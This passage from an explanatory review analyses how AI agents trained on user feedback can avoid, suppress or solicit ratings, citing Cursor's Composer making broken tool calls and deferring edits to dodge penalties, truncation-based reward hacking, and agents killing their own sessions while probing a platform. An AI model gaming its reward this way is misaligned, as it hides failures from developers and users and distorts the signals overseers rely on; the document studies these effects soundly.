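| Satisfies 600, discourages complaints | 60.0% | 1.2% | 99.2% |

If a missing rating counts as a failure, only the number of good ratings matters, so asking satisfied users for ratings helps a chatbot's score and discouraging complaints does not. If a missing rating counts as a success, only the number of bad ratings matters, so asking for praise gains nothing and the chatbot that discourages complaints ranks first. If the developer excludes missing ratings, either tactic lets a worse chatbot outrank the better one that uses neither.

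The rules also treat the coding task differently. If failure scores −1 and silence counts as failure, dodging is worth −1, so an attempt with a 20% chance of success is better. If silence counts as success, dodging is worth +1, which is better than even an attempt with a 99% chance of success.

Counting silence as failure penalises good work that draws no reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would leave a Love reaction. The model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users tend not to react positively even to appropriate ones. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier reduced the problem only marginally.

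Developers of coding and research agents can treat runs that end without a submitted result differently depending on the cause. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a run that ends with a malformed tool call gets −1, while one that runs out of time or space gets 0, because a larger penalty would discourage exploration. When agents keep checking their work and never submit it, *SWE-Master* (2026) forces them to submit so that the tests can score the result. It drops runs in which the container, the isolated environment where the agent works, breaks down.

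Dropping a run is safe if the agent could not have caused the missing score, as when the container fails to start and the agent never runs a command. If the container crashes later, the agent's own commands may have caused the crash.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Comparing each reward with a baseline for its task removes much of the incentive to avoid hard tasks. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, does this by generating several responses to a task and comparing each one's reward with the group's average. It also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but the examples here leave out that step.

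In ten tries at the coding task with a 20% success rate, the agent might dodge five times and make five attempts, one of which succeeds. A baseline computed from only the rated attempts is −0.6. The success then has an advantage of +1.6 and each failure has −0.4, so the advantages add up to zero. Training favours the successful approach over the failed ones, but it doesn't favour dodging over attempting. If the developer instead scored each dodge as 0 and included it, the baseline would be −0.3, and each dodge would have an advantage of +0.3.

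This protection fails if the agent can hide its failures selectively. Suppose two approaches each succeed in 20 of 100 tries, with a success rated +1 and a failure −1. The first leaves all 80 failures visible and the second only 20. The average score across the 140 rated tries is −0.43, so the advantages add up to about −17 for the first approach and +17 for the second. Training therefore favours hiding failures, although both approaches solve the task equally often. In a small group, only one attempt may get a rating. That attempt is then its own baseline, so its advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from it.

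Experiments with length limits show a similar effect. A reasoning model may reach its limit before it gives a final answer, leaving the program that checks answers with nothing to mark. Some developers drop these truncated responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that penalizing them would also penalize correct steps that came before the cut-off.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested the effect of excluding truncated responses from both the baseline and the update. The model had 7 billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Accuracy rose among responses that finished, but truncation steadily increased and overall accuracy, which counts truncated responses as wrong, fell. The report described this as a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without doing what the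 developers wanted. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, where responses rarely ran out of room, the model was no more accurate than one trained with truncated responses counted as failures.

In another version, truncated responses stayed in the baseline as zeros but did not contribute to the update. The results fell between those of dropping truncated responses and counting them as failures. This makes sense because the zeros lower the baseline and give finished responses a positive advantage on average. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses this method to train research agents.

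The increase in truncation doesn't prove that training favoured hitting the length limit to avoid wrong answers. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) also found more truncation after dropping truncated responses, and suggests that many of them were repetitive and that the model had no negative feedback to correct them. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), dropping a larger share of selected truncated responses made outputs grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Either the lack of a penalty for truncation or a gain from hiding failures could explain these results.

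Dropping truncated responses can still help. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found substantial benefits with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but only small ones on tasks that needed very long reasoning. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) warns that penalising truncated responses adds noise to training, yet in its final training stage, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the penalty improved performance and made answers more concise. The penalty does more harm when the limit cuts off many answers that would have been correct.

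### Does training teach selection?

These calculations show what training favours under particular assumptions. The argument that it teaches real AI systems to select their feedback has five premises.

The argument assumes that recorded feedback determines the reward. But in standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, the reward model supplies the scores, so a response gets one even if no user reacts to it. This is a strong objection to applying the policy-gradient calculation directly to most chatbots. Selection can still affect the data used to train the reward model, as Meta's refusals show, but it then influences the chatbot only through a new round of data collection. The assumption fits systems like Cursor's Tab better, since they learn directly from users' reactions.

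The agent's behaviour must also have a large enough effect on who responds. Users' habits and the topic of conversation may matter far more. If so, ratings of different behaviours would be similarly biased, and training would still rank the behaviours correctly. However, a small effect can be enough to reverse a ranking. The chatbot that satisfies 600 users would overtake the one that satisfies 700 if it raised the response rate of satisfied users from 2% to just over 3.1%.

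Training can reinforce only behaviours that the model tries. A model that never asks for a rating gets no reward for asking, so some forms of selection may never develop. Others rely on things models already do, such as asking follow-up questions, refusing requests and making formatting errors. Rare errors can spread quickly. *SynPlanResearch-R1* reports that smaller models often began producing many malformed tool calls after about 40 training steps, though it describes this as instability and not as a way to avoid bad scores. Cursor gives a more direct example, in which Composer learned to make broken tool calls while the company was discarding such calls from training.

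An agent can raise its score by doing better work as well as by influencing who rates it. If improving the work is easier, it could account for most of the gain. The main training run in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* suggests that the easier change may come first. The run counted truncated responses as failures, and about 40% of responses were truncated at the start. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because more responses finished, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. Accuracy among finished responses began to improve only later. Better work doesn't remove the reward for influencing who rates, so a model can learn to do both.

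Finally, the behaviour lasts only if nothing else in the process removes it. Developers test new versions, combine several rewards and fix loopholes, and any of these steps can remove it. Cursor argues that it is harder to fool real users than simulated tests, and that each attempt to exploit the reward in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible for a broken tool call, which interrupts someone's work. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that gradually gets better at choosing when to ask for a rating, because its users have nothing to complain about and its scores go up.

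None of these premises requires the system to want good ratings or to understand that people are rating it. A program that stored only two numbers, the probabilities of attempting a task and of dodging it, would learn to dodge the 20% task under the same update rule.

### Rewards that exist but go unseen

Training on recorded ratings gives a model no incentive to avoid failures that nobody records. Researchers have also studied agents whose goal includes rewards they can't see. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) analyses one such problem, known as apple tasting, in which a learner gets feedback only when it makes a positive prediction. A learner that rejects an apple without tasting it never finds out whether the apple was good, but a wrong rejection still counts as a mistake.

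*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to agents that take many actions in sequence. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in each situation, called a state, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A monitored process adds a second system, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor shows the agent either the true reward from the environment or nothing.

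The agent's goal is to maximise

E[Σ γ^t × (environment reward + monitor reward)]

where t counts the steps and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The environment reward counts even when the monitor hides it. If a supervisor leaves the room, for example, the task stays the same and the agent's mistakes are still mistakes. On the coding task, leaving the work undone would count as a failure worth −1 whether or not anyone saw it, so an attempt worth −0.6 would be better.

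The framework assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it can hide a reward but can't change it. In a riggable learning process, by contrast, the agent can influence which goal it learns.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which reduces its reward. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at some point to learn this. A common strategy in reinforcement learning is to assume that untested options are good and try them until the evidence shows otherwise. This strategy fails here because the agent keeps collecting the nearer coin without seeing its value, so nothing corrects its high estimate.

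A monitored process is solvable if some policy is best under every set of rewards consistent with everything the agent could observe. This is true whenever the agent can see every reward under at least some conditions. In an unsolvable process, the best policy depends on rewards the agent can never observe, so it can't learn which policy is best.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for both cases. If the agent has never seen the reward for an action in a given state, the algorithm assumes the lowest possible value. In an unsolvable process, it aims for the policy that does best under this assumption. An agent choosing between visible gold bars and a path whose outcome always stays hidden eventually takes the gold, even if the path leads to a larger treasure.

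Pessimism alone could stop the agent from looking for rewards that it might be able to see, so the algorithm sets aside some episodes for finding them. After n failed tries, it treats the chance of seeing a reward as at most 1 − e^(−β/n), where β controls how persistent the agent is. With β = 3, this limit is 26% after 10 tries and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards it never sees.

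Kazemipour and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent comes close to the best worst-case policy in all but a limited number of steps. That limit is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. In tests, the algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and roughly matched it on the other five. In one task where some states had a hidden penalty of −10, the older method kept visiting those states, while the new algorithm learned to avoid them. The tests used small simulated environments, and the algorithm has to count visits to each state and action, which is impractical for the vast number of conversations a chatbot can have.

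Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks to handle a larger problem. A simulated robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step it can ask for monitoring, which reveals the reward but deducts 0.2 points. The best policy is to water the plants properly and stop asking for monitoring after learning how.

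Three agents handled hidden rewards in different ways. The first trained a reward model on the rewards it saw and used the model's predictions everywhere. It soon stopped asking for monitoring and came close to the best possible score. The second treated hidden rewards as zero and constantly asked for monitoring. The third ignored steps with hidden rewards and learned to ask only when it was watering plants. For the second agent, watering a dry plant had a recorded value of 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without it, although the true values were 0.8 and 1. This partly explains why it kept asking, but not why it also asked on steps when it watered nothing, since monitoring then only lowered its reward by 0.2.

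The first agent's success depended on its reward model accurately predicting cases it could not see. In a room monitored only on the left side, the robot also watered the plants on the right correctly. But when Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti, which should not be watered, only to the unmonitored side, the robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants because it had never seen the penalty for doing so.

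To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models and chose policies that did well even under the more pessimistic ones. The robot then watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often as before, and watered familiar plants more. Longer training could also undo what an agent had learned. In an earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) reported that after 6 million steps the agent with a reward model performed worse and began to ask for monitoring again.

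## Whether a rating is given: avoided, suppressed and solicited ratings

An agent avoids a rating when it takes an action that leaves nothing to judge, such as a tool call that fails, instead of doing work that someone could judge. It suppresses ratings when it does the work but makes an unfavourable reaction less likely to reach the data. It solicits ratings when it makes a reaction more likely, usually by asking for one.

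Avoidance changes which work gets rated, while suppression and solicitation can change how likely users are to rate it without changing the work itself. For a given level of true satisfaction, recorded satisfaction depends on the ratio of satisfied users' response rate to dissatisfied users' response rate. An agent can raise this ratio by getting more satisfied users to respond or fewer dissatisfied ones. In the 1,000-conversation example, soliciting ratings from satisfied users until 12% of them respond gives 84 good ratings and 18 bad ones. Suppressing complaints until only 1% of dissatisfied users respond gives 14 good and 3 bad. Recorded satisfaction is 82.4% both times, but the number of ratings rises from 32 to 102 with solicitation and falls to 17 with suppression.

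Avoiding, suppressing and soliciting ratings can all be harmless. To tell when they are not, a developer can rank the agent's options by the score training would record, then by the score they would get if people rated everything. An act is a problem, whatever the agent's motive, if it ranks top by the recorded score but not by the other.

### Useful questions, justified refusals and polite requests

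Suppose a programmer's request has two equally likely meanings, and a correct edit scores +1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that guesses averages 0. If it asks first and then succeeds 90% of the time, it averages 0.8, or 0.7 after subtracting 0.1 for the programmer's time. On the coding task with a 20% success rate, an attempt averages −0.6, and asking a pointless question first lowers the average to −0.7. But if the reward covers only edits, both questions score 0, so the agent gains nothing by asking the useful question instead of guessing, and gains 0.6 by asking the pointless one instead of attempting the edit.

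*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, uses a language model to judge whether an agent had good reason to stop and ask for the user's approval. Unclear intent, several plausible interpretations and matters of personal preference count as good reasons. An agent does not have good reason to ask about a trivial or read-only step, or about something the user has already made clear.

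An agent that starts asking more questions may have been asking too few before, so the increase doesn't prove evasion. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, describes a small test in which an agent based on GPT-5-mini could ask the user questions during 10 research tasks. Unless instructed to ask before every action, the agent tended to make assumptions, even when critical resources were unavailable.

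Refusals have a similar threshold. If an honest refusal leaves the user 0.2 worse off, refusing is better than an attempt with less than a 40% chance of success. If the refusal goes unscored and counts as 0, training favours refusing whenever that chance is below 50%. Refusals are therefore justified below 40% and count as avoidance between 40% and 50%. A scoring rule can also discourage justified refusals. According to Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*, the company never counts a conversation as resolved if its agent says it cannot help. An agent trained on that count would get no credit for a justified refusal, so guessing would score at least as well.

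A polite request for a rating is harmless if the chance of asking doesn't depend on how the user feels. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes a coding interface that asks for a rating each time the agent finishes work on a command. The agent doesn't choose whom to ask, but users can ignore the request, and some sessions end without a rating.

### Composer's broken tool calls and postponed edits

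Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is the clearest published case of a deployed system that learned to avoid ratings. Composer reads files and runs terminal commands by making tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Composer had learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for those tasks. Training therefore favoured invalid calls over any attempt that scored below the baseline. Cursor fixed this by keeping examples with invalid calls in the data as negative examples. Its account doesn't explain how the problem was noticed.

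In the other case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a prompt is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply without a fix. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk. One possible explanation is a baseline that rises as the agent drops its worst edits.

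A check for missing data would have exposed the broken calls but not the questions, which stayed in the data without a penalty. Counting the discarded examples and the responses that contain an edit could reveal both problems without any user ratings.

Penalising every broken call may punish some agents for faults in the surrounding software. *Avalon-M1* (2026) warns that a developer can retry or drop a lost session, but that training treats a false score of zero as a real result. Dropping lost sessions isn't safe either. In the same project, agents probed the platform in 25 environments, including in 23 of 146 sessions of one hacking exercise. Some killed the process that ran their commands or moved system libraries, which ended their own sessions. There is no evidence that they did this to escape a bad score, but they would have escaped one under a rule that drops lost sessions.

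Cursor also reports results from A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error and doesn't say whether the tests came before or after the repairs.

If the first measure counts only edits that Composer made, avoiding risky edits could also raise it. Suppose that 80 of 100 edits are safe and users keep 90% of them, while 20 are risky and users keep 40%. Users then keep 80 of the 100 edits. If the agent replaces five risky edits with questions, users keep 78 of 95, or 82.1%, which is a relative gain of 2.6% even though they keep two fewer edits. The fall in dissatisfied messages is some evidence against this explanation, since needless questions annoy people, but it reflects only the users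 who wrote back.

Companies have little reason to invent faults in their own products, so Cursor's account is good evidence that both behaviours occurred. It can't show how common they were, how much they harmed users or how completely the repairs worked. Jackson and colleagues also don't report the rates of broken calls separately for tasks Composer was likely to fail and tasks it was likely to complete. Comparing those rates would be the best way to support their explanation, since the two might have risen together if the errors had spread simply because nothing penalised them.

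### Do real users make such tricks harder to sustain?

The broken tool calls give little support to Cursor's argument that real users are less forgiving than simulated tests. Users' reactions to them could not affect training while Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor also credits its own monitoring, not complaints, with catching the fall in edits.

Unforgiving users may also stop responding. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to conversational agents, some participants said they would stop giving feedback if the AI got basic things wrong more than twice. Others would abandon a task that wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

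Failure can also go unnoticed. *GAUGE* (2026) compared satisfaction against checkable results in conversations between agents and simulated users. Of the conversations that a panel rated as satisfied, 57.5% had failed the task. When the researchers made one agent progressively worse, its task success collapsed but satisfaction stayed flat. Among the degraded versions, human raters gave their highest score, 4.6 out of 7, to a transcript that broke off partway through the task. But these raters had nothing at stake, whereas a programmer soon finds out if code doesn't run. Cursor's claim is therefore more plausible for coding than for most other work.

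When an agent exploits a reward, it can reveal a loophole in simulated training as well as with real users, provided that someone examines what the agent did. *Avalon-M1* reports that many of the flaws in its environments were first found this way rather than by reviewing the code.

### Interviewers who skip questions

Survey interviewers have long been able to avoid work in a similar way. A filter question determines whether follow-up questions apply. For example, only people who say they have had a job are asked to describe it. An interviewer who falsely records "no" finishes sooner, and the follow-up answers look inapplicable instead of missing, much as a clarifying question from Composer left no edit to score.

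*Do interviewers manipulate responses to filter questions?* (Kosyakova, Skopek and Eckman, 2015) compared telephone and face-to-face interviewers in a German survey. The telephone interviewers were paid by the hour and monitored more closely, while the face-to-face interviewers were paid per case. As they gained experience, telephone interviewers tended to collect more positive answers to filter questions, and face-to-face interviewers tended to collect fewer. This fits the idea that interviewers learn what earns them more, but the study can't separate the effect of pay from that of monitoring, because both differed between the two groups.

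Josten and Trappmann (2016), in *Interviewer Effects on a Network-Size Filter Question*, studied a German panel survey that asked people how large their social networks were. An interviewer who recorded a small network could skip up to 15 follow-up questions. The answers hardly varied between telephone interviewers, who earned an hourly wage, but varied strongly between face-to-face interviewers, who earned a fee for each case.

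Face-to-face interviewers work in different areas, where people's networks may really differ in size. To allow for this, Josten and Trappmann estimated each area's typical network size from the telephone interviews, which the survey assigned to interviewers at random. The follow-up questions began only in the survey's third wave, so they could also compare network sizes before and after. Introducing the questions reduced the network sizes that face-to-face interviewers recorded. This is stronger evidence of manipulation than a difference between face-to-face and telephone interviewers, because the change came when the shortcut became available. However, experience within a wave had no significant effect, which gives little support to the idea that interviewers learned the shortcut gradually.

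Respondents can also shorten an interview by falsely answering "no" to filter questions. *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* compared telephone answers with administrative records and found strong support for the view that people underreport for this reason. A low rate of "yes" answers therefore doesn't prove that the interviewer cheated.

The survey researcher Lukas Olbrich and colleagues found that audio-recording face-to-face interviews substantially reduced errors that were probably deliberate. Interviewers who know they are being recorded can change their behaviour at once, but a model in training changes only if the developer responds to what monitoring reveals by changing the reward or the data.

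### Sellers who hide bad reviews

Online retailers can suppress ratings after customers have submitted them. In January 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the fashion retailer Fashion Nova used review software to post four- and five-star reviews automatically and hold lower-rated ones for approval. According to the complaint, the company approved none of the hundreds of thousands of reviews it held from late 2015 to November 2019. Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million, and the FTC made the settlement final that March.

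Fashion Nova called the allegations inaccurate and deceptive (D'Innocenzio, 2022, *FTC fines fashion retailer for suppressing negative reviews*). In a statement quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Fashion Nova to pay $4.2M to settle claims*, the company said it had inadvertently failed to complete the approval process during a period of rapid growth and had since posted the reviews that met its terms. The settlement left open whether the failure was intentional, but the effect on the average rating would be the same in either case.

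Hiding reviews below four stars can make very different products look identical. Suppose 40% of one product's reviews give five stars, 20% give four, 10% give three, 10% give two and 20% give one. Its true average is 3.5. Another product gets five stars in 20% of its reviews, four in 10% and one in the remaining 70%, so its true average is 2.1. With the lower reviews hidden, both products show an average of 4.67.

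Hidden reviews still exist, so a company can restore them. The settlement required Fashion Nova to post all reviews of products it still sold, except obscene, unlawful or irrelevant ones. If a seller asks only pleased customers for reviews, there may be no negative reviews to restore. The FTC wrote to 10 review-management companies to warn them that avoiding the collection or publication of negative reviews violates the FTC Act.

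### Silence counted as a solved problem

Some vendors of customer-service agents count a customer's silence as a success. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. According to Fin's pricing page, a resolution is confirmed when the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed when the customer stays silent for 24 hours after Fin's last answer. Intercom bills for an assumed resolution even if the customer left in frustration, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation can count as resolved even after a customer asks for a person, if Fin is set to collect information first and the customer never provides it.

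HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* (August 2026 version) and Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describe similar rules with longer waits and different safeguards.

| Agent | When silence can count as a resolution | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin | After 24 hours | Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for help |
| HubSpot's customer agent | After 72 hours | The agent must have shared a source or performed an action |
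| Zendesk's messaging agent | After 72 hours | An AI evaluation must confirm that the response was relevant |

These safeguards have gaps. At HubSpot, negative feedback that arrives after the 72 hours doesn't change a conversation's status. Intercom's deduction applies only if the customer returns to the same conversation, so if the customer phones instead, the conversation may still count as resolved. A user raised this problem on the company's forum in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* is a complaint from another business customer, Wright, but it describes one customer's experience and gives no error rate.

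A change of definition alone can raise the reported resolution rate. In May 2026, Zendesk separated verified resolutions, where further signals confirm a satisfactory outcome, from contained ones, where the agent handled a request without human involvement or follow-up (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). Zendesk bills only for verified resolutions, but its main resolution rate now includes both. If 50 of 100 conversations are verified and 20 are contained, the rate rises from 50% to 70% without any change in the agent.

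It is not clear whether assumed resolutions affect training. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Intercom had trained its Fin Apex model with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes", including on how to tell a resolved issue from a frustrated customer. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* says that one large customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Neither account says whether the model was rewarded when a customer went silent. If it was, part of such a gain could come from customers who gave up.

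Intercom's rule would also discourage useful questions, the opposite of what happened at Cursor. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, no resolution is recorded. Suppose a guess is right 50% of the time, and half the customers who get a wrong answer leave without asking for more help, which counts as a resolution. Guessing then has a recorded resolution rate of 75%. If Fin asks first, 25% of customers might leave, and Fin might answer 90% of the others correctly. Its recorded rate would be 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%. Training on this score would favour guessing, although asking solves 67.5% of problems and guessing only 50%.

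Intercom seems aware of the difference between the two kinds of resolution. It says Apex 2.0 asks for clarification instead of guessing, and on Fin's product page it reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than for the previous version. Confirmed resolutions exclude customers who left without saying anything, but an agent can raise the number of confirmed resolutions by prompting more satisfied customers to say thanks.

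### Agents that ask for ratings

There seems to be no published study from 2026 that shows a trained agent learning to request ratings selectively. In the closest work, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan simulated selective feedback, but no agent chose whom to ask. The simple average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points.

Some existing products allow selective requests. Zendesk lets a business request a rating when a conversation reaches a chosen resolution state, or when the agent reaches the end of a procedure. Suppose that 60% of conversations reach the end of the procedure, and that 80% of those customers are satisfied, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 60% of all customers are satisfied. If only customers who reach the end are asked for a rating, and all of them answer, the recorded figure is 80%. An agent trained on that figure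 could raise it further by not finishing the procedure in conversations that were going badly.

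## Who gives the ratings: choice of rater and loss of users

An agent's score can also rise because the mix of people rating it changes. Suppose programmers are satisfied with 90% of a chatbot's answers and students with 60%. If each group supplies half of the ratings, recorded satisfaction is 75%. If the students stop supplying ratings, it rises to 90% even though no answer has improved.

An agent can influence who rates it in three ways. It may pick its rater, for instance by sending its work to a programmer for review. Its style may attract programmers and put students off. Or students may try it, find it disappointing and leave. In each case, even if every rating is honest, the score will be too high for the population the developer had in mind. A user who ignores the thumbs buttons still leaves a conversation in the logs, but someone who has left the product or never tried it adds no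 conversations to count.

### Who rates chatbots

Researchers know little about the people who rate chatbots. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes user research on feedback tools as scarce and names one notable exception, a survey of ChatGPT users from May 2023. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports the survey's 526 responses. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had seriously used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than others to click thumbs up or down, and people with earlier AI experience were more likely to write comments, but both associations were weak. Among 78 respondents who had not used the feedback buttons, the most common reason was that they didn't know about them.

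In this survey, 84% of participants had given feedback, but this figure doesn't show how common feedback is among all users, because Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through forums for active ChatGPT users and asked about feedback when screening other participants. They say the sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor its raters.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined usage logs of about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues also had a language model judge the mood of the developers' messages, and it classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive.

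*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) studied students who used an AI tool for feedback on English essays. Half of them never opened the tab with the grammar comments. The rest rated about 3% of the comments they viewed, and 92% of those ratings were likes. The 588 ratings came from 259 students, but ten heavy users, with a median of 18.5 ratings each, probably supplied about a third, so a simple average gives them far more influence than the other students.

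Nobody knows how much any of these figures differs from the satisfaction of all users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* mentions a deployed system with a measured quality of 34% and an estimated true quality of 83%, but the higher figure comes from the company's own correction method. Developers can't assume that raters are always harsher or always kinder than other users.

Feedback that users give during a conversation is more common, but it has its own selection problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled just over 100 conversations by hand. Some came from WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and others from LMSYS, where people compare models. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback on the previous answer, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards.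 Most of this feedback was negative.

Only users who send another message can give this kind of feedback, and about a third of the conversations in Nam and colleagues' data had only one user message. Conversations with a negative mood lasted about ten turns and neutral ones four, so frustrated users who persist contribute more turns to the data.

In both datasets, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for not refusing inappropriate requests, and many of the LMSYS users who gave praise were trying to get around a model's safety rules. However, the automatic classifier used for this analysis had found only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labelled conversations.

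Developers choose their paid raters, but often say little about the choice. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, applies warnings from survey research to AI training. Raters tend to agree with what they see, repeat the same answer to save effort, and get tired. These problems mostly cause measurement error. On selection, the paper reports that many papers don't mention who the raters were, and that the studies it surveyed generally used fewer than 20. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers still make such choices in very different ways and often give partial reasons or none.

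### Choosing raters and attracting users

A chatbot usually can't choose its rater, because the person who asks the question also judges the answer. An agent working inside a company may have more choice. If a coding agent can request a review from any of several colleagues, it can learn which one approves most often. With a reward of 1 for approval and a baseline of 0.75, sending work to a reviewer who approves 90% of it gives an average advantage of +0.15, while sending the same work to one who approves 60% gives −0.15. The developer could give each reviewer a separate baseline, but the stricter reviewer's baseline becomes out of date once the agent stops sending them work.

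Evidence that a chatbot changes its own audience is harder to obtain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share with such signs rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. Growth in conversations about risky topics such as relationships could not explain all of the rise, because the share also rose within those topics.

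Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more willing to disclose their problems, or whether different people were giving feedback than before. They suggest that new models may change who uses Claude, who rates it and how users behave, but they don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

Even an improvement in the model could produce such a trend. Suppose 90 of every 100 ratings follow a technical failure and 10 follow a personal conversation. If the developer halves the failures, 45 ratings follow failures and 10 still follow personal conversations. The personal share rises from 10% to 18%, although personal conversations are no more common. In the Claude data, the flagged interactions also received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a shift towards them could raise recorded approval.

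### When dissatisfied users leave

Attrition can raise a chatbot's score without any change in its answers or in how often people rate them. For example, a chatbot might start with 500 programmers and 500 students and gain no new users. The share of each group that returns for the next round equals the share that is satisfied, which is 90% for programmers and 60% for students.

| Round | Programmers | Students | Average satisfaction |
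|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 75% |
| 2 | 450 | 300 | 78% |
| 3 | 405 | 180 | 80.8% |

The covariance formula for nonresponse bias also gives this rise, with the chance of staying in place of the chance of responding. Because both equal satisfaction here, which the formula below calls s, the covariance is just the variance of s:

rise in the average = Var(s) / E[s]

In the first round, each group is 0.15 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0225. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.03, or three percentage points.

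The 80.8% figure is accurate for the remaining users, but a developer would be wrong to read it as progress, because the number of satisfied users falls from 750 to 585 and then to about 473.

New users slow the decline but don't remove the bias. If 50 programmers and 50 students join each round, the number of programmers stays at 500, because 50 also leave. The number of students falls to 125, at which point 50 leave each round as well. Average satisfaction then settles at 84%, although it would be 75% among each round's new users.

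Training on this population can make the imbalance worse. An update that raised programmers' satisfaction to 92% and lowered students' to 57% would reduce the average from 75% to 74.5% in the original population, which had equal numbers of each. In the settled population, where four out of five users are programmers, it would raise the average from 84% to 85%. An A/B test on current users would therefore favour the update, however many people took part. Over time, programmers would increase to 625 and students would fall to about 116, which would raise the average to 86.5%.

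### Models of retention

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this process for any system that a developer keeps retraining on its users' data. If N is the number of users in a group, then

N next round = N × ν(R) + b

Here R is the group's average loss (a measure of how badly the system serves it), ν(R) is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and b is the number of new arrivals. Standard training minimises the average loss over all current users, so a group that shrinks has less influence on the next version.

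Two groups that start out equal in size can become very unequal. In one of the paper's examples, the system produces a single number, half the users want −1 and half want +1, and the loss is the squared distance from what a user wants. The average loss is lowest at 0, where every user has a loss of 1. When chance raises the +1 group's share to 51%, the number with the lowest average loss moves to 0.02. If the fraction of a group that stays is e^−R, where R is the group's loss, the larger group keeps 38.3% of its users and the smaller one 35.3%. After equal numbers of new users join each group, the larger group's share is about 51.1%. The gap keeps growing until the system serves the larger group almost exclusively.

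Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to protect the worst-served users, even when the developer doesn't know which groups exist. Instead of the average loss, training minimises

E[max(loss − η, 0)²]

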